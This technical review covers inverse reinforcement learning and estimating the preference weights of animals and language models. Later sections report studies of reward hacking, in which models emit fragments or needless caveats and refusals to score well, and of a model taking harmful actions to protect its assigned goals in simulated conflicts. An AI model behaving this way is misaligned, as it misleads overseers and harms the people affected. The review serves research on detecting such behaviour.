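Comparing predicted and observed choices can reveal a bad fit that matched totals hide. For Louis with his habit, the fitted model matches the totals but predicts that he goes to location 4 on 28% of runs, when he goes there on only 21%. With about 330 runs, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this mismatch four times out of five.

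Changing the options is often more efficient. If the experimenter opens only locations 1 and 4, the fourth animal goes to location 4, which implies a hay weight of at most 0.57. If only locations 3 and 4 are open, it again goes to location 4, which implies a weight of at least 0.67. Estimates from different sets of options should agree to within their standard errors, but these two do not.

Such a contradiction shows that the linear model has failed, but not why. The trained agent that undervalues location 3 would give the same two answers, even though its preferences are linear. In that case, the analyst would need to look at the agent's value estimates.

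The experimenter can also swap the foods at locations 1 and 2. An animal that cares only about food should follow the food it prefers. Louis would still make his habitual visits to location 1, whatever it contained.

### Objectives left off the list

The list of objectives may be too short. Suppose the demonstrator also cares about a quantity $m$ that the analyst hasn't listed, with a coefficient $u$ on the same scale as the fitted vector $\boldsymbol{\theta} = \beta\mathbf{w}$. If $m$ rises and falls with the listed objectives, so that $m = \sum_i c_i r_i$, then

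$$\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{r} + u\,m = \sum_i (\theta_i + u\,c_i)\, r_i,$$

and the analyst attributes the effect of $m$ to the objectives that accompany it.

For example, Louis might like shade as well as food, and each location might have half as much shade as hay. If $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is (5, 5) and $u$ is 4, the fit gives (7, 5), and his hay weight appears to be 0.58 instead of 0.50. If he disliked shade, the fit would underestimate his hay weight. The model predicts his choices perfectly in this maze, so comparing predicted and observed visits would reveal the error only after the experimenter moved the shade.

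Economists call this omitted-variable bias, and Benac and colleagues describe their work as similar in spirit to methods for assessing it. When $m$ is only loosely related to the listed objectives, the formula is approximate, and some of the effect shows up as a poor fit. Even then, the cause can be unclear. If only location 1 is shady, and the shade adds 0.1 to its score, Louis's visits to the four locations are 34%, 12%, 34% and 20%. With the habit and no shade, they are 33%, 13%, 34% and 21%. Telling these two explanations apart would take thousands of runs, but only a few dozen if the experimenter could remove the shade.

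Listing every conceivable objective creates a different problem, because two of them may always rise and fall together. Weight can then shift from one to the other without changing any prediction, so the analyst learns only their combined importance.

### Learning what the objectives measure

Another approach is to start with the names of the objectives and learn how to measure them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, do this for human values such as sustainability and comfort. They assume that everyone agrees on what each value means but that people weigh the values differently. The method has two stages:

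1. For each value, experts compare pairs of trajectories and state how much better one is than the other. A neural network learns a reward that reproduces these comparisons. Together, the rewards form the reward vector.
2. For each agent, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights that best reproduce its own trajectories.

The experts have to say how much better a trajectory is, because the weights depend on the units of each reward. The comparison of trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$ on value $i$ is therefore a number between 0 and 1,

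$$y = \frac{e^{A_i(\tau)}}{e^{A_i(\tau)} + e^{A_i(\tau')}},$$

where $A_i$ is the trajectory's total on that value. People would find it hard to supply such numbers, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest using ratings on a fixed scale instead. The weights would then describe how people trade one rating point for another.

They prove that if the reward is linear in $p$ known features, comparisons among $p+1$ well-chosen trajectories are enough to determine it. Their experiments used many more. In a simulation of route choice on part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values, the network learned the rewards almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons per value. In a firefighting simulation with 400 states and two values, professionalism and proximity, it had 10,000 comparisons per value. It did less well there because the true rewards followed rules that depended on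 the situation. The comparisons in both simulations came from the true rewards, not from people.

Demonstrations from several demonstrators can also help to identify the reward vector. Chester's runs show only where the hay is, and Milo's show only where the carrot is. *Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines such evidence in a method called multi-objective inverse soft-Q learning. The method infers a reward vector for each demonstrator and penalises differences between these vectors, because it assumes that demonstrators disagree about weights but agree about what each action yields. If some trajectories lack preference labels, a separate network predicts the weights behind them.

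Because the reward vector is shared, the method can produce behaviour for weights that no demonstrator had. Yang and colleagues report that the method approached the demonstrators' performance when every trajectory was labelled and remained competitive when labels were few and noisy. These results measure the learner's performance, not the accuracy of the weights.

*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) has a similar aim but needs only two sets of demonstrations, each with a different preference. It generates the policies between them and trains one model that can follow any of the trade-offs. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) learn a reward from each expert and then maintain a probability distribution over the weight each expert's reward should have. Those weights describe how to balance the experts against each other and don't show how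 any one expert balances hay against carrot.

In Cherukuri and Lala's formulation, a person prefers one policy to another if the first scores higher under some allowed weight vector, which can differ between comparisons. If all non-negative weights are allowed, a preference for location 1 over location 3 shows only that location 1 is better on at least one objective. Such comparisons provide very little information about anyone's weights unless the same weights apply to several of them.

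### Pooling demonstrators with different weights

Combining demonstrators without allowing for their differences can be worse than using either one alone. Suppose an experimenter pools equal numbers of runs from Chester, who always goes to the hay, and Milo, who always goes to the carrot. Their average meal is (0.5, 0.5). Minimizing regret gives a hay weight between 0.4 and 0.6. An animal with such a weight, like Louis, would go to location 3, where neither Chester nor Milo ever goes. A maximum-entropy fit with non-negative weights does even worse, because it gives $\boldsymbol{\theta} = (0, 0)$, which makes two perfectly consistent animals look like one that chooses at random.

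The same thing happens with human feedback. *PrefMoE* describes how a single reward model has to average incompatible signals when annotators disagree, and it trains several specialised models instead.

Shah and colleagues use a mixture of $K$ types of demonstrator, each with its own weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ and share $p_k$ of the data, and a set $C$ of forbidden states common to all of them. Their method, multi-objective constraint inference, repeats four steps:

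1. Calculate the probability that each trajectory came from each type:
$$\rho_{ik} = \frac{p_k\,P(\tau_i \mid \mathbf{w}_k, C)}{\sum_j p_j\,P(\tau_i \mid \mathbf{w}_j, C)}.$$
2. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities.
3. Update each type's weights with the maximum-entropy gradient, counting each trajectory in proportion to $\rho_{ik}$.
4. Among the states that no one visited, find the one whose prohibition would make the data most probable, and add it to $C$. Continue until the improvement falls below a threshold.

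Suppose the two types in the maze start with $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ at (5, 2) and (2, 5). The method gives a 94% probability that a visit to location 1 came from the hay-loving type. The next update moves the two types further apart, and the method soon separates Chester's runs from Milo's.

On a five-by-five grid, the method inferred the constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of demonstrator. It took 0.69 seconds, while the earlier methods took 0.29 and 8.90 seconds. The learned weights had the right signs for the main likes and dislikes of both types of demonstrator.

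However, the mixture accounts for little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues reran their method with a single type, the constraint error averaged 0.0267 over 50 datasets, compared with 0.0233 for two types. The second type raised the log-likelihood by 0.033 per trajectory, or about 0.7 for 20 trajectories. They describe this gain as statistically significant, but the Akaike information criterion, a common model-selection rule, requires a gain of at least 1 for each extra parameter, and a second type adds several. An analyst who didn't know there were two types would probably have chosen the single-type model.

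Hard constraints can express the fourth animal's rule. If locations 2 and 3 are forbidden for having too little hay, any hay weight below 0.57 explains why the animal prefers location 4 to location 1. But the animal never visits location 1 either, so step 4 would forbid locations 3, 1 and 2, in that order, if it started from the maximum-entropy fit and used the 0.05 threshold from the 50-dataset comparison. These constraints would explain the behaviour perfectly, so the weights could not be inferred from it.

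The analyst must also choose the number of types, $K$, in advance. Choosing too few merges different preferences, and choosing too many splits one preference into several. *Estimation of Different Reward Functions Latent in Trajectory Data* (Saito and Arai, 2024) applies the same kind of alternating procedure to the movements of people around airport gates, where no one knows the true number of types.

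An analyst can't tell from unlabelled runs whether Chester and Milo are two animals or one animal whose tastes change from day to day. Knowing which runs belong together, and in what order, makes it possible to tell. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable* (2023) divides each demonstrator's record into segments with different goals and infers a separate reward for each. On several animal datasets, this approach predicted behaviour better than existing methods.

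## Estimating weights from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. As in the guinea-pig maze, there is then one choice followed by its reward, but with far more options.

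The known objectives are scores that the analyst can calculate for any response. A short program can count words or measure readability. For a quality such as helpfulness, developers usually train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. These scores form the reward vector $\mathbf{r}(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$.

### The log-ratio equation

Developers usually start from a model that already writes well, called the reference model, and train it to score higher without changing too much:

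$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)\big] - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's own responses, and $\alpha$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. (Most papers call this price $\beta$, which here is the rationality parameter.) The penalty replaces the entropy bonus of the maximum-entropy section, and the solution changes only slightly:

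$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)}.$$

To check this, solve the formula for $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ and substitute the result into the training objective. For a single prompt, the objective becomes

$$\alpha \log Z(x) - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is at its highest, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

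Taking logarithms gives an equation that is linear in the rewards:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y) - \log Z(x), \qquad \boldsymbol{\theta} = \mathbf{w}/\alpha.$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt. Writing $\phi$ for the log-ratio on the left and comparing two responses $y$ and $y'$ removes it:

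$$\phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y') = \boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\big(\mathbf{r}(x,y) - \mathbf{r}(x,y')\big).$$

Suppose there are two objectives, helpfulness and brevity. In one pair of responses, the first is more helpful by 1 and less brief by 1, and its log-ratio is higher by 1. In another pair, the reward difference is (0.5, 1) and the log-ratio difference is 2. The two equations are

$$\theta_1 - \theta_2 = 1, \qquad 0.5\,\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 2,$$

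so $\boldsymbol{\theta} = (2, 1)$. Dividing by the sum gives weights of (2/3, 1/3), and the sum itself gives $\beta = 3$ and $\alpha = 1/3$. Two equations with two unknowns almost always have a solution, so a third pair is needed to test the model. A reward difference of (1, 1), for example, should come with a log-ratio difference of 3.

With many responses, the analyst can use a regression:

1. Collect several responses to each of many prompts.
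2. Calculate each response's log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model, and subtract.
3. Score each response on every objective.
4. Subtract each prompt's average from its log-ratios and from its scores, which removes $\log Z(x)$.
5. Find the $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ that best predicts the log-ratios from the scores by least squares.

The maze shows why the reference matters. Suppose a simulated guinea pig starts out going to location 1 on 70% of runs and to each of the other three on 10%. A developer then trains it with weights (0.5, 0.5) and $\alpha = 0.1$. At the optimum, it goes to the four locations on 57%, 8%, 22% and 13% of runs. A maximum-entropy fit that ignores the starting habit gives carrot a negative weight. Compared with that habit, however, locations 1 and 2 have both lost 19% of their visits, so their log-ratios are equal and the hay weight must be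 0.5.

### What the equation requires

The analyst needs the reward models that the developer used, or close substitutes. If one is missing, the estimated weights on any listed objectives that correlate with it will include its effect. The scores must also be scaled as they were in training, because some training programs divide each score by its spread before combining them. If helpfulness has twice the spread of brevity, nominal weights of 0.5 each then act like weights of 1/3 on raw helpfulness scores and 2/3 on raw brevity scores.

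The reference must be the model from which training with rewards began. Developers often fine-tune a model on example answers before this stage. An analyst who compares the final model with the original one would attribute the effects of both stages to the rewards.

Training must also come close to its optimum. If it stops early, the log-ratios are too small, which makes $\beta$ look too low, and the weights may also be wrong. Some training methods make $\beta$ meaningless even when they converge. For example, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) normally divides a response's reward by the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't affect training.

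Finally, the objectives must not rise and fall together. In the example above, an error of 0.2 in the second log-ratio difference barely changes the first weight, from 0.67 to 0.65. Suppose instead that the reward differences were (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), with true log-ratio differences of 2.9 and 2.8. The same error would change the weights from (0.67, 0.33) to (0.34, 0.66). An error of 0.2 is small for a log-probability summed over hundreds of tokens.

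Real log-ratios contain errors of this kind because a network can't set the probability of every response separately. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings of responses by log-ratio with rankings by reward models trained on the same data. The log-ratios relied more on superficial features of the wording and usually lost more accuracy on paraphrased or translated responses. Training that raises the log-ratio of one response can also lower that of another with the same meaning. An analyst can measure these errors by including paraphrases in the regression, since two paraphrases with equal scores should have equal log-ratios.

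Tokens that both models are very unlikely to write cause a further problem, because their log-ratios can still be large. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) therefore weights each token's log-ratio by its average probability under the two models. The paper also notes that, under mild conditions, any model is the optimal result of training any other model on some reward, namely the log-ratio between them. The existence of a reward that fits is therefore not evidence of anything. The useful test is whether the listed objectives predict log-ratios held out from the regression.

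### Models trained on known mixtures

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested a consequence of the equation. If the equation holds, the log-ratio of a model trained on a weighted mixture of rewards is the same weighted sum of the log-ratios of models trained on each reward alone, apart from a constant for each prompt. They trained a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on each of 20 simple programmed rewards, such as vocabulary diversity, formality and readability. They trained 32 more versions on mixtures of 2 to 16 of these rewards with known weights, and compared each with the model the equation predicts.

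With GRPO, the prediction was closer than the reference model to the trained model in all 32 cases, and its median KL divergence from the trained model was 24% of the reference model's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of ranked responses instead of the model's own new ones. With DPO, the prediction was closer in only 13 of 32 cases, and its median KL divergence was 105% of the reference model's. The researchers had to adjust the strength of the predicted change for both methods, because these training setups discard the scale of the rewards. The adjusted predictions for DPO still earned about the right reward. A model can therefore earn the right reward without having the probabilities an analyst would need to infer its weights.

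The log-ratios of the 20 GRPO models also varied along about half as many effective directions as the models' rewards did, whereas under the equation the two numbers should be equal. Some differences between rewards evidently had little effect on the trained models, so weights that depend on those differences would be very hard to recover from the models' behaviour.

Hamidieh and colleagues estimate mixing weights from scores rather than from a trained model. They regress a new reward's scores on the scores of the old rewards, or on the log-ratios of the models trained on them. When the new reward is an exact mixture, regressing on the old rewards' scores returns the true weights by simple algebra, regardless of how the models behave. A test of weight recovery would instead regress the log-ratios of the model trained on the mixture and compare the estimated weights with those used in training.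 The 64 models trained on mixtures with GRPO and DPO are well suited to this test.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a recovery test, but for risk tolerance rather than preference weights. The researchers fine-tuned an open model to preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those targets. Risk tolerance is a single number, so the experiment doesn't show whether an analyst could separate the weights of several overlapping objectives.

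### Weights on polite speech

Analysts can also infer weights on objectives that played no explicit part in training. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of human politeness from cognitive science. In its task, someone has baked a cake, written a poem or given a presentation and asks a speaker for an opinion. The prompt states the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars. The language model then picks what the speaker would say from four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing".

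The cognitive model has three objectives, fixed in advance:

- informing: the log-probability that the listener infers the true number of stars;
- being kind: the number of stars that the listener expects on hearing the remark;
- appearing well: the log-probability that the listener infers the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

The probability of a remark grows exponentially with the weighted sum of the three objectives, as in the Boltzmann model. For example, suppose the cake deserves one star. "Terrible" might leave the listener 80% sure of this and expecting 1.2 stars on average, while "not amazing" might leave the listener 30% sure and expecting 2.2 stars. "Terrible" scores $\log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98$ higher on informing and $2.2 - 1.2 = 1$ lower on kindness. If we ignore the third objective, a speaker who uses the two remarks equally often gives informing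 and kindness almost equal weight.

Murthy and colleagues first asked each language model which remarks were literally true of which ratings. They then estimated the weights, the projected balance and the noise level together by Bayesian inference. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, a little reasoning and a moderate amount. On a scale where 0 is pure kindness and 1 is pure information, even a little reasoning moved the projected balance about 0.23 towards information. Prompts that told the models to be informative, kind or both shifted the estimates in sensible directions, and the shifts were larger than those the same instructions produce in people.

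The study also followed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through further training, with two preference datasets and two training methods. Most of the change in the estimated weights came in the first quarter of training. Qwen's weight on informing stayed higher than Llama's with both datasets. UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on informing more than the other dataset, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

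The estimated weights cannot be checked against true ones, because nobody trained these models on the three objectives. The fitted parameters predicted held-out answers with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn parameters, so the fit captures part of the pattern, though other objectives might capture it as well. The comparison with people is also complicated because the human participants used a scale of zero to three hearts instead of one to five stars, and the weight on kindness depends on how much one heart or star is worth.

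### Weights on payoffs in games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, infer weights from games in which a language model plays against a scripted partner. If the model ends with $X$ tokens, the partner with $Y$, and the environment with a benefit of $E$, the model's utility is proportional to

$$\theta_{env}\,E + \theta_m(1-\theta_a)\,X + \theta_m\theta_a\,Y - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y|.$$

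Here $\theta_m$ is the weight on money, $\theta_a$ is the share of that weight given to the partner's money, $\theta_{eq}$ is the dislike of inequality, and $\theta_{env}$ is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ sum to 1, so their scale can be separated from the noise parameter. A negative $\theta_{eq}$ means a preference for inequality.

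An analyst may learn little about these weights from an action without also knowing how far ahead the model plans. Suppose that each token given to a common fund returns 0.5 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, and that only money matters. In a single round, giving is worthwhile only if $\theta_a$ is above 0.38. But if the partner copies the model's previous move, a token given now also brings back 0.8 in the next round. A completely selfish model that plans ahead would then give in every round except the last.

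Abels and colleagues therefore estimate five features of the model's decision-making along with its preferences: how noisy its choices are, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random. The prompt includes the partner's rule, so the analyst doesn't have to guess what the model expects the partner to do.

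The researchers used three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, and three games: contributing to a public good, avoiding a shared loss and managing a common resource. Each game had 500 scenarios. They gave the models 24 personas, 23 of which had definite target weights, such as all the weight on the environment or equal weight on money and equality. The prompts described these priorities in words, not numbers.

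The inferred weights broadly matched the intended priorities, but how closely depended on the model, the game and the objective. The intended priorities are useful for comparison, but they aren't true weights. If a persona is supposed to care only about the environment and the estimate puts some weight on money, the inference may be wrong, or the model may have followed its instructions imperfectly. Training models on known weights would reduce this ambiguity, though the training might be incomplete.

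### Reconstructing a general reward

Three other studies start from models trained on a known reward, but they infer a general reward function instead of weights on named objectives. All three compare responses from before and after training.

Joselowitz and colleagues trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text. They reconstructed the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation of a text. A maximum-margin method adjusts the weights so that non-toxic examples score higher than toxic ones. The resulting reward classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. In a simpler demonstration where the model completed sentences with a single adjective, the reconstructed and true rewards had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.40.

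These results are weak evidence about what the models learned. The method takes non-toxic text as its good examples and toxic text as its bad ones, so the analyst has already chosen which quality the reward should capture. The size of the reward is also arbitrary because the loss, as printed, keeps falling as all the weights grow, provided the good examples already score higher on average. The researchers found eight versions of the reward that classified text about equally well but gave it very different scores. They regard this variety as a strength because each version could represent a different human preference, but it is a problem for anyone trying to find the one reward that shaped a model.

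Bou and colleagues calculate a similar posterior distribution over weights. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and one from the original, and treat the probability that the trained model's response is better as a logistic function of the difference in reward. On toxicity, the inferred reward gave the trained model's response the higher score in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On helpfulness, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both models.

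They divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed every time, and they conclude that this greatly reduces the ambiguity of the reward. Its log-determinant, a measure of its volume, was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 for a single-round version with similar accuracy. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether data arrive in one batch or five, so the difference must come from the amount of data or from approximations in the calculation. The narrowing is also modest for each weight. Llama-3.2-1B represents each text with 2,048 numbers, so if every weight had a prior variance of 1, the standard deviation of a typical weight fell by only about 20%.

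The most practical test was to train a new model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the new model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the original reward, and the text remained fluent.

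*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs rewards to detect this kind of failure. The method mixes one response from the trained model with several from the original, all to the same prompt, and trains a neural network to pick out the trained model's response. The best possible network's score for each response equals the response's log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The method therefore needs only sampled responses, not the models' probabilities.

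They tested it on Llama-2-7B, trained separately with five known reward models. The Spearman rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way in 84% to 88% of cases. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

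A second network then breaks each reconstructed reward down into features, which the researchers label by looking at the text that activates them. They treat features that are unusually active in a small set of known hacked responses as possible signs of hacking. Examples include padding, needless caveats and stock refusals. A score based on these features ranked a hacked response above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time. The breakdown gives weights on interpretable features, but the method discovers those features only after reconstructing the reward, so there are no true weights for comparison. Beigi and colleagues state that their purpose doesn't require recovering the exact training reward.

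### Why a matching reward can have the wrong weights

Two rewards can agree closely even when their weights are very different. Suppose a developer trains a model with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on politeness, and an analyst estimates 0.3 and 0.7. If the helpfulness and politeness scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8 across responses, the true and estimated rewards have a correlation of 0.95. If the scores are also normally distributed, the rewards rank about 89% of response pairs the same way. Both figures are higher than any that Beigi and colleagues obtained, even though the estimate misidentifies the more important objective. If the scores were uncorrelated, the correlation between the rewards would fall to 0.61.

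One of the five reward models in the test, ArmoRM-8B, combines scores on several objectives. The test could therefore have checked whether the reconstruction balanced these objectives correctly, but the paper compares only the total scores.

Both the Bayesian and the contrastive method could estimate weights directly if the analyst replaced the learned features with known scores. Given one response from the trained model and one from the reference model, the probability that $y$ is the trained model's is

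$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot(\mathbf{r}(x,y)-\mathbf{r}(x,y'))}}.$$

Suppose $\boldsymbol{\theta} = (2,1)$ and the analyst compares one response from the trained model with one from the reference model. A response that scores 1 higher on the first objective and 1 lower on the second comes from the trained model 73% of the time. One that scores 0.5 higher on the first and 1 higher on the second comes from the trained model 88% of the time. The analyst can therefore estimate $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ by logistic regression on sampled responses, even for a closed model, as long as the reference model is also available. To check the estimates, the analyst would need models trained on known mixtures of these scores, preferably including some mixtures of closely correlated scores.

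### Different prompts, different estimates

A model may also appear to have different weights in different situations. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices that seven language models made between pairs of outcomes, and these utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. But the paper then tested the rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". Abels and colleagues found something similar. They gave their models 15 tests of economic preferences, ten established and five new, and translated the answers into the same objectives as the games. The resulting preferences did not consistently predict how the models played, although preferences and decision-making parameters fitted to one game did help to predict play in the others.

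In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) varied the form of the question while keeping the underlying choice the same. They first used separate comparisons to estimate the importance of 14 goals and the severity of 18 harms. They then paired each goal with each harm to create 252 conflicts in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could protect its goal only by doing something harmful. They asked the model to answer each with a single token and calculated the log-odds of the harmful answer from its token probabilities. A weighted sum of importance and severity explained 56% of the variation in log-odds across held-out conflicts, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone.

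Placing 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios changed the log-odds approximately as follows:

$$\text{new log-odds} = -7.53 + 1.10 \times \text{old log-odds}.$$

The slope is close to 1, so the model traded goals against harms at roughly the same rate as before. But because of the constant, the formula predicts that the model would choose the harmful option only about 8% of the time in a conflict where it originally did so 99% of the time. An analyst who estimated weights from the short prompts and assumed that nothing else mattered would badly overpredict harm in the scenarios.

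The form of the answer mattered as well. For the same 94 conflicts, the harmful option came up this often:

| How the model responds | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| Picks one of two labels, read from token probabilities | 37.5% |
| Describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Chooses a software tool to use | 73.8% |
| Acts in a simulated inbox, with the conflict stated | 45.3% |
| Acts in the inbox, but must work out which action protects the goal | 25.4% |
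| Acts in the inbox, and must also find the relevant messages | 2.8% |

In one arrangement, token probabilities predicted actions almost perfectly. The researchers inserted one of the two answers into the conversation as if the model had given it, then asked the model to act. It took the harmful action 98% of the time after the harmful answer and 3% of the time after the refusal. This shows that the model acts consistently with an answer already in the conversation, but not that it would have made the same choice if nobody had asked the question first.

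In 84% of the runs in the last row, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it, so the 2.8% figure could easily mislead an analyst into inferring a strong aversion to harm. Among the runs that did reach a decision, about 17% were harmful. Counting the unfinished runs as refusals would lower the log-odds of harm from about −1.6 to −3.5, and an analyst estimating weights from them would mistake a failure to find the relevant messages for a moral preference.
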